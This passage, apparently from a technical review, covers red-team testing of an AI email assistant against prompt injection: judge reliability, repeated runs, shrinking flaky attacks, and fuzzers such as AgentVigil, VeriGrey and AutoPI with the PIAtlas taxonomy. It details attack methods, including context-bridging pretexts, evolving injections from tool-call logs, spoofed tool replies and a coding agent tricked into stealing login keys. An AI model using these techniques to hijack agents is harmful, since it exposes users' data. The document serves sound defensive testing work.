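In *Beyond the Payload*, the judge's three false positives and three misses cancelled out, so the judge and the human annotators found the same overall rate, 10.42%. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare two defences but still be unreliable at deciding whether a particular email is an attack.

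*PISmith* reports that its judge's false-positive rate is no more than 2%, which is 4 divided by all 200 runs. But only clean runs can produce false positives, so if half of the runs were clean, the rate in the sample would be 4%.

Model judges seem to be much less reliable on long runs. *PISmith* used GPT-4o-mini to judge mostly single responses, and its verdicts matched people's in 98% of cases. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same model to judge long sessions in which agents ran shell commands. There, its agreement with people had a kappa of only 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and it tended to miss compromises. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), newer judges agreed well with people on whether an agent had read certain files, but did poorly when the verdict required following every action through a long log.

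Nguyen and colleagues also scored each run with a program that checked for concrete evidence, such as stolen files or changed credentials. Across 19 models, attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs according to the judge and 15.4% according to the program. For individual models the gap could be large, and either score could be the higher one. GPT-5.4 looked safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo under the judge (12.6% against 16.8%) but less safe under the program (19.6% against 7.5%).

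A judge needs explicit criteria on which to base its verdict. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies that use language models in oracles for ordinary software. Just over half reached a verdict without any specification. Mughal and Bilal point out that the term "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how someone obtained a verdict but gives no reason to trust it. The email assistant's developers can give the judge the employee's request, the list of permitted calls and the written rule, and require it to name the call that broke the rule. A program can then confirm that the call is in the log.

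Mughal and Bilal also found that researchers usually assess an oracle by how closely it resembles a known one, and less often by whether it catches planted faults. The developers can easily plant faults here by inserting a forbidden call into some logs of clean runs, then count how many the judge catches. They should leave the hostile email in the log, since the judge will read it too and might follow its instructions.

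### False alarms when failures are rare

A judge that is wrong about 1% of clean runs sounds accurate. But suppose only 0.1% of the assistant's runs really fail, and the developers test 100,000:

```
real failures:    100,000 × 0.1%  =    100
clean runs:                         99,900
false alarms:      99,900 × 1%    =    999
share of alarms that are false:  999 / (999 + 100)  ≈  91%
```

This assumes that the judge catches every real failure. About nine in ten alarms are false, and the measured failure rate is 1.1%, or 11 times the true one. In general, if r is the true failure rate, f the share of clean runs that the judge flags and s the share of real failures that it catches:

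```
share of alarms that are false  =  (1 − r)·f / ( (1 − r)·f + r·s )
```

The share of alarms that are false depends at least as much on the target as on the judge. *ASEval* tested eleven models with its attacks designed for agents, and on average about a third of runs failed. At the error rates in the table, roughly 6% of alarms on those agents would be false, compared with 97% on an assistant that fails in 0.1% of runs. A judge validated on weak targets can therefore become nearly useless when the target is well defended.

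Subtracting the expected false alarms from the total is unreliable because a small error in the judge's estimated false-alarm rate can greatly change the result. If that rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate would double from 0.1% to 0.2%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 labelled clean runs, but these studies used about 200.

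Sending the judge fewer clean runs helps more. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) has a program inspect the final state first and uses a language model only for the runs the program can't decide. A human expert agreed with the model on 70 of 76 such runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had read the injection before it stopped. If a program could settle 95% of the assistant's clean runs, the 999 false alarms would fall to about 50.

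A second judge could help too. If it also flagged 1% of clean runs, and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, both would flag only about ten clean runs. But models trained on similar data probably share some mistakes. In *ASPI* (2026), two language-model judges agreed on attack success more closely than three human raters did (0.942 against 0.775 on kappa scales). Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and comparison with people is better evidence. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a committee of three models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.92 with the human consensus, against 0.53 for the single judge.

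Checking a relation between two runs avoids the need to judge each answer, but it also produces false alarms. Researchers manually examined 967 violations from the 560,000 tests of rewritten inputs (the paper's introduction gives 937) and found that 62% were real faults and the rest were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) reports that the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was a bad rewrite, such as a misspelling that made "capital" unrecognisable in a question about a country's capital. In question answering, 31% of false alarms came from a similarity measure that failed to match two ways of saying the answer was unknown.

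Rerunning failed tests exposes some of these false alarms but not others. The researchers reran all 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times in total, and 28% failed every time. Among false alarms caused by a bad rewrite, 46% failed all ten runs, compared with 21% of real faults. At most 11% of false alarms caused by a faulty comparison of the answers failed every time, because the model's answers often changed on a rerun and then satisfied the relation.

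### How many times to run each email

Finding failures that occur only sometimes still requires repeated runs. An email that hijacks the assistant in 5% of runs passes one run 95% of the time. The chance that it passes all n runs is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 59. So 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| True failure rate | Seen in 1 run | Seen in 3 runs | Seen in 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
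|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 299 |

The table assumes independent runs, so each one must start from the same mailbox with no memory of earlier runs. A few repeats can reveal failures that a single run would miss. In *ASEval*, 47.4% of cases with agent-specific attacks caused the targeted harm at least once in three runs, but only 21.8% did so all three times. One run per case would have exposed about 34%.

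Repetition also multiplies a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean runs and the developers reject any email flagged at least once in 59 runs, they will reject 45% of harmless emails. The rule "one failure is enough" works for the log of tool calls, where a program can recognise a violation with certainty. With a judge, someone should confirm each flag, or the rule should require several flags.

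Every repeat uses a run that could have tested a new email. Suppose the developers can afford B runs and give each email k of them. If a share q of emails can hijack the assistant, each with probability p per run, then:

```
expected number of working attacks found  =  (B / k) × q × ( 1 − (1 − p)^k )
```

With 14,400 runs and one working attack in every hundred emails, the results are:

| Runs per email | Found if each works 5% of the time | Found if each works 50% of the time |
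|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 72 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| 59 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Running each email once finds the most attacks when new emails are plentiful and easy to produce. The assistant's 1,440 combinations don't limit the supply, because a tester can run ten wordings of one combination instead of running one wording ten times. If writing and checking an email takes as much work as several runs, it becomes worthwhile to run each email a few times.

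A sensible campaign would therefore run every new email once, then repeat any that broke a rule or came close, for example by making the model propose a forward that the permission check blocked. The repeats confirm the failure and measure how often it happens.

The second stage doesn't need a fixed number of runs. In sequential testing, the tester updates the evidence after every run and stops when it is strong enough. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies a standard version, the sequential probability ratio test, to the question of whether an agent still passes 90% of its runs or has dropped to 80%. The test allows a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a drop and a 10% chance of missing one. It keeps a running score:

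```
start at 0
each pass:      add ln(0.80 / 0.90)  =  −0.12
each failure:   add ln(0.20 / 0.10)  =  +0.69
stop at −2.25:  the agent is fine
stop at +2.89:  the agent has got worse
```

Twenty passes in a row are enough to end the test, and so are five failures. *AgentAssay* reports that a fixed-size test needs about 109 runs, while this one is expected to need 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The figure of 34 looks too low, because the usual approximation gives about 54 in both cases with these settings, so the saving is closer to half. The test takes longest when the true rate lies between the two values it is trying to tell apart, so developers may want to set a maximum number of runs.

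### Shrinking an email that fails only sometimes

Hypothesis reports a test as flaky when a failing input passes on replay. In ordinary code, this usually means the test depends on something it should control, such as the clock or data left over from an earlier test. But if a malicious email succeeds in 5% of runs, the test will pass on replay 95% of the time, so a real attack can look like a badly written test.

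The remedy is to run each email several times within a single test and base the result on the number of violations. If the test runs each email 20 times and fails when at least three runs produce a violation, an email that causes a violation 30% of the time will fail the test on 96% of attempts. An email that causes one 5% of the time will fail it on only about 8%, so the developers should also save every individual violation.

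During shrinking, a chance failure does more damage than a chance pass, because it lets the shrinker delete something that matters, while a chance pass only keeps an irrelevant word in the email. Suppose an email makes the test fail in 30% of runs, and removing its claim of authority cuts this to 2%. If the shrinker tries 200 variants without the claim, the probability that at least one fails the test is 98%. The shrinker would accept that variant and continue from an email that rarely causes a failure.

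In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) addressed this problem for a lift-dispatching system and a small mobile robot. Delta debugging is a general method of shrinking a failing input. It splits the input into parts, tests each part and what remains without it, keeps any smaller version that still fails, and then repeats the process with smaller parts. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear. Like other shrinking methods, it normally relies on one run of each candidate.

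Their basic version runs each candidate 30 times and first checks whether it fails about as often as the original. The original's odds of failing must be less than 1.68 times the candidate's, so if the original email caused the failure in 9 of 30 runs, a shortened one would have to cause it in at least 7. The second check is whether the failures are of the same kind. One input can cause several different failures, so without this check a shrinker might start with an email that gets an invoice forwarded and end with one that causes an unrelated mistake in the summary.

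At three seconds per run, running the email assistant 30 times on each of 100 candidates would take two and a half hours. To reduce the number of runs, Valle and colleagues developed a faster version of the algorithm that runs each candidate once and accepts it if it fails in the expected way. If the candidate passes, the algorithm runs it 30 times before rejecting it. The algorithm also stores earlier versions of the input, so it can go back to one if a shortened input turns out not to reproduce the failure reliably.

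They found that shortened inputs often failed more reliably than the originals, because the cuts had removed events that added randomness. Shortening emails might have the same effect, since a long message gives the model more to react to. However, ordinary business text can also make an injection more convincing, and results from lifts and robots may not carry over exactly.

Another approach, probabilistic delta debugging, estimates how likely the failure is to depend on each sentence. The shrinker updates these estimates after each test, then tries deleting the group of sentences with the largest expected reduction. In its usual form, this method also treats a single result as reliable. To use it on the assistant, the developers would have to make the update account for the chance that a test passed or failed by luck, so that one surprising run changes the estimates only a little.

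### What a stored regression test should record

For a sorting function, the failing list is all the developers need to save. An email that works 30% of the time needs a longer entry. The 13th injection in the fixed suite might look like this:

```
input:      the request, the whole mailbox and the hostile email, saved as files
class:      body, claimed authority, plain English, forward an invoice, end
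model:      exact version identifier and date of the runs
settings:   temperature, developer's instructions, tools, defences switched on
oracle:     recipients rule, version 3, applied to proposed calls
baseline:   9 failures in 30 runs
threshold:  reject the new version if any of 60 runs fails
```

Cho and colleagues' tool stores the original and rewritten inputs, both outputs, whether the relation held and whether the test was valid. Someone can use these to check a verdict later, but to repeat the test under the same conditions they would also need the model version and settings, which are not among the listed fields.

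Comparing results with the baseline shows whether a change helped, even when the test still fails. If the baseline was nine failures in 30 runs, three failures in another 30 would suggest an improvement, though with so few runs the difference could be luck. The oracle's version belongs in the entry because a stricter oracle can raise the failure rate even when the assistant hasn't changed.

The threshold for rejecting a new version depends on the rule and the oracle. The rule on recipients allows no exceptions and a program checks it, so one violation is enough. If an attack email still works 5% of the time, sixty runs give slightly more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

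Detecting a falsified summary may require a judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, a threshold of three failures in 30 runs would catch, in 99.8% of replays, an attack that works 30% of the time. It would raise a false alarm on about one clean entry in 300. But with 200 clean entries in the suite, about half of all replays would contain at least one false alarm. As the suite grows, the developers need either a higher threshold or a second set of runs for any entry that fails.

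An old baseline is a poor guide after the code around the model changes. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against a simple command-line agent and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, with the same model and tasks. Only 102 of 456 (22%) succeeded again. The different tools and instructions probably explain much of the drop, but some replays would have failed anyway, because the researchers chose each attack for having worked in a single run. An attack that works half the time would fail about half of its replays even in the original agent. The developers should therefore measure the baseline in fresh runs and leave out the run that first exposed the failure.

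## Using each run's result to choose the next input

In a campaign that runs every new email once, the simplest fuzzer chooses the next email by picking a seed at random and changing it. If each run returns only the oracle's verdict, a fuzzer can't do much better than this against a well-defended assistant, because nearly every verdict is the same.

Suppose one email in 1,000 hijacks the assistant. A fair coin toss provides one bit of information. Learning whether an email hijacked this assistant provides about 0.011 bits on average, so almost 90 runs provide as much information as one toss. The 999 failed attacks also all get the same verdict, even if the model ignored most of those emails but proposed forwarding the invoice after reading one of them.

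Detecting partial success makes the search much shorter. Suppose an attack needs a pretext that the model accepts, the right tool and the right recipient, and each new variant has an independent one in ten chance of getting each of these right. A fuzzer that detects only complete success needs 1,000 variants on average. One that detects each gain and builds on it needs about ten variants for each part, or 30 in total. This assumes that later changes leave earlier gains intact, which a rewriting model doesn't guarantee, but the difference is so large that even a rough signal of progress could help.

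### Why branch coverage transfers poorly

Fuzzers for ordinary code usually choose the next input using branch coverage, a record of which way the program went at each decision. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *VeriGrey* that each branch represents a distinct behaviour, so an input that takes a branch for the first time probably reveals something new. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) acknowledges that coverage is an imperfect signal even for ordinary code, since a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault.

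The connection is much weaker for an agent, because the important decisions happen inside the neural network. The code around the model is mostly a loop that sends the conversation to the model, reads the tool request, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. That loop runs the same way whichever tool the model chooses. Each tool has its own code, so branch coverage can register the first time the model uses it, but little after that. For example, the email assistant may run exactly the same lines to forward an unpaid invoice to a stranger as it did to forward a lunch menu to a colleague.

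For example, Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) built FLARE, a fuzzer for systems in which several agents work together, and compared it with three other fuzzers on 16 open-source applications. In a chess simulation, all four reached 100% branch coverage, but only FLARE produced a run in which the agents interacted in a permitted order. FLARE had an advantage because it tracks those orders while it searches and can change the agents' configuration as well as the user's input. The applications are also tiny, at 80 to 550 lines of code, which makes it easy to run out of new branches.

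Branch coverage is still a sensible signal for testing the sanitiser, the permission check and the output renderer, but the fuzzer needs a different signal to test the model's choices.

### AgentVigil: success across many tasks

In *AGENTVIGIL*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker can see only whether an attack succeeded, for example by checking whether the stolen data arrived. Because a single result gives so little information, they tested each injection on many tasks. A template that hijacks the agent in 6 of 20 tasks is a better seed than one that does so in 2, and the fuzzer can rank the two using only their success counts.

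AgentVigil's seeds are templates that Wang and colleagues collected from earlier research, online sources and their own ideas. They include role play, imitation of the pipeline's delimiters and obfuscated text, with blanks for the model's name, the user's task and the attacker's goal. After testing a template on a random sample of tasks, the fuzzer calculates a score:

```
score = (tasks hijacked / tasks tried) + C × (newly hijacked tasks / tasks tried)
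```

Here, a task is one user task paired with one injection task, and it is newly hijacked if no earlier template had succeeded on it. Suppose C is 1, template A hijacks 6 of 20 tasks, none of them new, and template B hijacks 4, of which 3 are new. A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.35, so the fuzzer ranks B higher despite its lower success rate. This score, AgentVigil's intermediate signal, makes the search less likely to keep refining a template that succeeds repeatedly on the same easy tasks.

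AgentVigil chooses the next seed using a tree that links each template to those it came from. Like PROMPTFUZZ, it adds a bonus to the score of templates that the search has rarely visited. Testing a new template counts as a visit to each of its ancestors, so the bonus shrinks for families of templates already explored. Both fuzzers follow GPTFuzz, which is described in *GPTFUZZER* (2023). GPTFuzz starts at the root of its tree and repeatedly moves to the best child, with some chance of stopping early so that it can also pick older prompts, whereas AgentVigil compares all templates directly.

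AgentVigil then picks at random from the same five mutation types as PROMPTFUZZ, and GPT-4o-mini rewrites the template. None of the five uses information about why a template failed.

Wang and colleagues ran ten rounds of three new templates each on 142 AgentDojo tasks, against an agent using o3-mini. They did the same on 99 tasks from VWA-adv, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, this time with GPT-4o and ten new templates per round. The attack success rate here is the share of tasks that at least one template hijacked:

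| Benchmark | The benchmark's own attacks | AgentVigil's seeds | After fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv | 36% | 54% | 70% |

On AgentDojo, better seeds account for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained, and the search accounts for the other 8. Some of those 8 may come from having more attempts, since this kind of success rate cannot fall as the fuzzer tries more templates. But the feedback probably did help, because the rate rose markedly more slowly when Wang and colleagues replaced the scoring and tree selection with random choice. They replaced both at once, so it is unclear how much each contributes. When they started from AgentDojo's own attacks instead of their collected seeds, the search stopped improving after about four rounds.

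The five best templates also hijacked 65% of 173 AgentDojo tasks that the search had not used, compared with 34% for the benchmark's attacks. On two other models, they hijacked fewer of these tasks than the benchmark's attacks did: 19% compared with 25% on GPT-4o, and 4% compared with 8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Feedback from one model adapts the templates to that model, which is another reason to repeat the search when the model changes.

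A more basic weakness of AgentVigil's score is that it depends on some attacks succeeding. If every template fails on every task, they all score zero and the search is random again. This is most likely with well-defended targets, where testers most need guidance.

### VeriGrey: the sequence of tool calls

VeriGrey, the fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues built, gets information from failed runs by recording which tools the agent used. This makes it a grey-box fuzzer. Recording the calls takes little work, because a programmer only has to mark the places in the agent's code where it invokes a tool. For each user task, VeriGrey then works as follows:

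1. It wraps every tool in a small function that logs the call and its arguments, then runs the tool as usual.
2. It builds one seed for each injection task from a standard template, runs the agent on each seed, and stores the sequences of tool calls.
3. It chooses an injection from the pool and decides how many variants to make. The injection gets one variant if its run used a new tool, another if the run contained a new transition from one tool to the next, and another if the whole sequence was new.
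4. A language model writes each variant, using the old injection and the tool calls that followed it.
5. It runs the agent on each variant. If the agent carries out the injection task, VeriGrey saves the attack. Otherwise, it adds the variant to the pool if the sequence of calls is new, and discards the variant if not.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until every injection task has succeeded or the budget runs out.

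The rewriting in step 4 also differs from AgentVigil's. Models have become less likely to follow an instruction unrelated to the user's request, however urgent it sounds. Zhang and colleagues therefore prompt the rewriting model to invent a reason why the user task requires the injection task, a technique they call context bridging. In their main example, a user asks the coding agent Gemini CLI to fix a bug and then scan the code with a third-party security scanner that an attacker controls. The agent ignores the scanner's plain request to read a secret file, but complies when the scanner's reply presents the file as necessary for the fix.

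The rewriting model uses the log to identify why the injection failed. If the agent never strayed from the user task, the pretext was unconvincing. If the agent attempted the injection task but could not finish it, the next variant should give more detailed instructions.

An attacker emailing a company would have to guess what the employee will ask the assistant, so attacks tuned to a known request may work less often in practice. But a request for a summary of the week's messages would be easy to guess.

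### How much the feedback contributed

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate campaign for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with at most 100 runs of the agent per campaign. Each campaign had an average of 8.7 injection tasks, so the budget was only about 11 runs for each. The success rate is the share of injection tasks that the agent carried out at least once within the budget:

| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Gain in percentage points |
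|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

In every campaign, the same model ran the agent and wrote the attacks. A low attack success rate could therefore mean that the model resists injections well or that it writes them badly.

The baseline is a black-box fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues wrote themselves, inspired by AgentVigil, whose code was not public at the time. It keeps every variant and rewrites each one once, without AgentVigil's scoring or tree search, so the table doesn't establish that VeriGrey is better than AgentVigil.

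A more useful comparison comes from switching off VeriGrey's two main features one at a time, which Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. Adding the baseline fills in the case where both are off, although its rewriting instructions are not quite the same:

| | Without tool-call feedback | With tool-call feedback |
|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 37.7% (baseline) | 44.0% |
| Rewriting to fit the user task | 59.6% | 70.7% |

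Fitting the injection to the user task contributed more than feedback did. Feedback added about 6 points with general rewriting and 11 with task-specific rewriting, possibly because the agent has to accept the pretext and start on the injection task before its tool calls can reveal much.

AgentDojo classes some injection tasks as hard, partly because they take more steps, and feedback mattered most on these. Removing it cut their success rate from 43.3% to 21.6%, while the rate on easy tasks fell only from 88.1% to 79.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewarding new tool calls favours injections that lead to the long, complex sequences hard tasks require. The experiment seems to have removed the tool calls from the rewriting model's instructions as well as from the selection of seeds. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the rewriting model the log rather than from the rule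 about new sequences.

Zhang and colleagues also tested defences on about a third of the user tasks. Repeating the user's request after every tool call cut the baseline's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A filter that allowed only the tools needed for the user task cut VeriGrey's rate much further, to 17.4%. Such a filter also leaves the fuzzer with fewer new tools and sequences to find, so the feedback probably becomes less useful.

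In a smaller test on Gemini CLI with ten injection tasks, VeriGrey succeeded at nine and the baseline at six. One of the three extra successes was stealing a user's private login keys. Twice the agent accepted the pretext but failed to carry out the theft. Each attempt used a different shell command, and a later one worked.

These results are already weak evidence about current models. GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen-3 235B all date from 2025, and *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found that at most 0.7% of VeriGrey's tests succeeded against Gemini-3.7-Flash. The ablations are still useful evidence that tool calls can guide a search, at least when the agent sometimes starts on the injection task.

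### Four runs of the email assistant

Suppose the employee asks for a summary of supplier messages, and the developers apply VeriGrey's rule to the names of the tools that the model proposes to call. They record the proposals before the permission check, so that a blocked call still appears in the log. A first run with a standard seed produced the sequence search, read. The fuzzer then tries four new emails:

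| Run | Proposed calls | What is new | Kept? | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search, read | Nothing | No | 0 |
| 2 | search, read, read | Transition from read to read; sequence | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | search, read, forward | Forward tool; transition from read to forward; sequence | Yes | 3 |
| 4 | search, read, read, forward | Sequence | Yes | 1 |

The permission check blocks the forward in runs 3 and 4, so a black-box fuzzer would record four identical failures. Under the tool-call rule, the fuzzer discards the first email and makes six variants of the others. Three of the variants come from run 3, the first run in which the model produced a call to forward anything.

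The number of variants each run receives depends on the order of the runs. If run 4 had come before run 3, with both emails unchanged, run 4 would have received three variants and run 3 only one.

### How the signal misleads

Run 2 gets twice as many variants as run 4, although in run 2 the assistant only opened a second message. The hostile email may not even have caused this, since a sampling model varies its tool calls anyway. Before the search begins, the developers could run the request perhaps 20 times with a clean mailbox and store every sequence of tool calls, so that the fuzzer would ignore most of the ordinary variation.

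That doesn't help when a new sequence is a good response to an attack. Suppose the assistant has a tool for reporting suspicious messages. The first email clumsy enough for the assistant to report would produce a new tool, transition and sequence, and so receive three variants, as many as run 3. The fuzzer would use part of its budget to imitate an attack that the assistant had recognised. The developers can prevent this by giving no credit for such tools, but they have to think of each one in advance.

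The opposite error is to discard a dangerous email because it produces a familiar sequence of tool calls. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to forward an invoice to the accountant, and the attacker wants the payroll file sent to an outside address. With a clean mailbox, the assistant calls search, read and forward. With the hostile email, it makes the same three calls but sends the invoice to the attacker's address. An oracle that checks only whether the payroll file was sent counts this as a failed attack. A fuzzer that compares only tool names finds nothing new, so it discards an email that can already change who receives the invoice. The developers' rule on recipients would have caught this run, which is a reason to check every property on every run, not just whether the planned injection succeeded.

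Including the arguments in the comparison solves this problem but can make the fuzzer keep too many emails. VeriGrey logs each tool's name and arguments together as one label. If two calls match only when every argument is identical, a slightly different search phrase makes the whole sequence new, so the fuzzer would keep almost every email, much like the version of VeriGrey without feedback. Ignoring arguments would be just as bad for Gemini CLI, where one shell tool can run any command, so the attempts to steal the login keys could all look the same.

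A compromise is to group the arguments by what matters for security. For the forward tool, the developers could sort recipients into those the employee named, other known contacts and strangers, and attachments into none, the requested file and any other file. That turns one tool into nine distinguishable actions. Sending the requested invoice to a stranger now counts as new, while rewording a search doesn't. The developers have to choose the groups by hand, and a badly chosen group will hide the differences within it.

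Some attacks don't change the tool calls. An injection that falsifies the amount due in a summary needs only search and read, so the signal can't distinguish a partly successful injection from one that had no effect. To tell them apart, the fuzzer would have to compare the summary with the true figures.

An email can also produce a new sequence without being any closer to a successful attack. The developers could add a score for how far each attack got: whether the retriever picked the email, whether the model proposed a call the employee hadn't asked for, whether that call would break a rule, and whether it went through. He et al. use similar stages to find where a failed test stalled, and AgentFuzz rewards prompts that bring execution closer to a dangerous operation. With such a score, the search can settle on emails that always produce a forward and always get blocked. Keeping a few emails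 just because their sequences are new gives the search other attacks to build on.

A language model can also interpret a failed run directly. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a system that puts the previous injection, the target's response and the permitted part of the execution log into the instructions for the next attempt. The response can reveal things that tool names can't, such as that the target treated a sender as implausible. The quality of the next attempt then depends on whether the rewriting model interprets the failure correctly, and its interpretation is harder to check than a list of new sequences.

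None of these signals ensures that the attacks vary. A hundred emails could produce a hundred different sequences even if every email claims the finance director's authority, so the developers need to count separately how many attack techniques the emails use.

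## Measuring how many kinds of attack a test has covered

Suppose a campaign against the email assistant ends with 200 emails that each made it break one of the developers' rules. That count is a poor measure of how varied the attacks are, because a rewriting model can easily turn one working email into 200. The attack success rate doesn't measure variety either. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one email succeeded, a single pretext that works in every scenario gives a rate of 100%.

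Suppose two fuzzers are each tested on 100 scenarios. Fuzzer A breaks 80 of them, always by claiming the finance director's authority. Fuzzer B breaks 40, using ten techniques in four scenarios each, and one of those techniques is the same claim of authority. A's success rate is twice B's, but if the developers train the model to ignore claims of authority, all 80 of A's attacks may stop working. The assistant will then appear fixed to anyone testing it with A, even though 36 of B's attacks will still work.

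An attacker needs just one technique that works, so a test that leaves out the weakest point overstates how well the assistant resists. If R(c) is the share of scenarios that survive the best attacks of class c, then:

```
lowest R(c) among the classes tested   ≥   lowest R(c) among all classes
```

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) makes this argument and cites a Google DeepMind result. Gemini 3.8 Flash survived in 60% of scenarios against a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to imitate a turn of the conversation. A search may therefore use a technique poorly even when it is free to use it.

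### What to count

A measure of breadth needs a rule for when two attacks count as different. Five rules are in use, and each count can grow without any new kind of attack:

| Unit | Two attacks differ when | How to inflate the count |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings | Their text differs | Paraphrase, change capital letters, add filler |
| Embedding distance | A language encoder places them far apart | Add irrelevant text or change the topic |
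| Tools reached | They make the assistant call different tools | Give one pretext several goals |
| Injection techniques | Their construction differs | Pack several techniques into each email |
| Consequence, method and environment | Any of the three differs | Repeat one method with every goal in every field |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing attacks by their embeddings requires no list of techniques, but attacks that are similar in meaning aren't always similar in construction, or the reverse. The embeddings of an email that asks for an invoice and one that asks for a forwarding rule may be far apart even if both emails rely on the finance director's authority.

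In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) clustered 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, using an encoder instructed to represent how a text is constructed. Among pairs of templates with the same set of techniques, 98% shared a cluster when both came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% did when they came from different benchmarks. The rate for random pairs was 15%. The clusters depended more on each benchmark's writing style than on the techniques.

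The log makes it easy to see which tools the attacks reached and which parts of the assistant no attack has touched. But a list of tools reached only records the damage, and a single pretext could cause all of it, so a long list doesn't show that the test covered many kinds of attack.

ASPIRE, the tester that He and colleagues built, counts combinations of consequence, method and environment (the place the injection arrives). Counting this way can show that a technique works from attachments but not from subject lines. The number of combinations also grows quickly. The developers' four goals and four fields give 16 combinations for a single construction class, and all 16 might exploit the same gap in the permission check.

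A count of techniques is hard to inflate by rewording, because changing capital letters, for example, leaves the technique the same. Combining techniques in one attack can still inflate the count. An email that claims authority, sets a deadline, imitates a system notice and forbids a refusal counts as four techniques, even if the claim of authority would have worked alone. Shrinking the email before counting would remove the unnecessary parts but would require many more runs.

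### The PIAtlas taxonomy

To count techniques, someone has to list them. Damianakis and Psounis built their list, PIAtlas, by asking which parts of an injection an attacker can change while the request stays the same. They divide a model's handling of an instruction into six decisions, such as working out where the text came from and weighing the reasons to comply. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives one class:

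| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | 26 | Cancelling the employee's request |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | 5 | 14 | Formatting a passage like a tool's reply |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is to a filter | 8 | 29 | Writing the instruction in a reversible code |
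| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 32 | Claiming the finance director's authority |
| Scenario framing | The situation | 4 | 13 | Presenting the forward as part of a story |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 3 | 18 | Forbidding the assistant to refuse |

That makes 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The published taxonomy has 131, and AutoPI adds one entry for a technique that had none.

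Most attacks combine techniques, and the median benchmark template uses three techniques from two classes. Benchmarks also leave out whole classes. AgentDojo's templates use four of the six classes, omitting scenario framing and output coercion, so a good result on them is no evidence about those two.

Real attackers may also favour different classes of attack than benchmark writers do. LLMail-Inject was a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant with live defences. In a sample of 4,000 templates from the competition, 69% used obfuscation, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates. Most competition entries failed, so the 69% figure reflects what attackers tried rather than what worked.

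### AutoPI: a sweep through the list

AutoPI uses PIAtlas as a generator. It attacks each scenario, meaning one user task paired with one injection task, in three phases:

1. It tries the benchmark's own attack template as a seed.
2. A language model writes one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, using the taxonomy's definition and usually an example.
3. The model rewrites each failed injection up to three times, keeping the sub-technique. A judge model diagnoses each failure, for instance that the agent treated the text as data.

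```
1 + 132 + (132 × 3) = 529 attempts at most
```

The search stops at the first success. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, and the attacker wants the colleague to receive a phishing link. The seventh attempt succeeded by imitating an error message.

Damianakis and Psounis compared this sweep with a simpler strategy that spends every attempt rewriting the seed. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, on about 950 AgentDojo scenarios. Both strategies had 529 attempts per scenario:

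| | Sweep through the taxonomy | Rewriting one strong seed |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Techniques with a success, of 34 | 31 | 20 |
| Techniques found by attempt 100 | 24 | 20 |

Rewriting the seed broke far more scenarios than the sweep but found no new technique after attempt 100. About 99% of its successes kept at least one technique from the seed. Running both strategies, with a slightly larger budget for the seed strategy, broke 70.6% of scenarios and covered 32 techniques. The sweep therefore added 12 techniques but raised the success rate by only 2.4 percentage points over the seed strategy alone. A developer who looked only at the success rate would probably drop the sweep.

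This result depends heavily on the seed. AgentDojo's template was written for AgentDojo's scenarios. On IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios, the template broke none, 528 rewrites of it broke 12, and the sweep broke 14.

The 31 techniques do not cover all of Qwen's weaknesses. The search stops at the first success, so it tried techniques near the end of the list, including most kinds of obfuscation, less often. Splitting the instruction into fragments, rewording it, and appealing to emotion never worked in the sweep but did work for other attackers.

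### Is the comparison circular?

AutoPI generates its attacks from PIAtlas, and its coverage score counts PIAtlas entries, so a high score might only mean that the generator followed its instructions. Damianakis and Psounis took three precautions against this.

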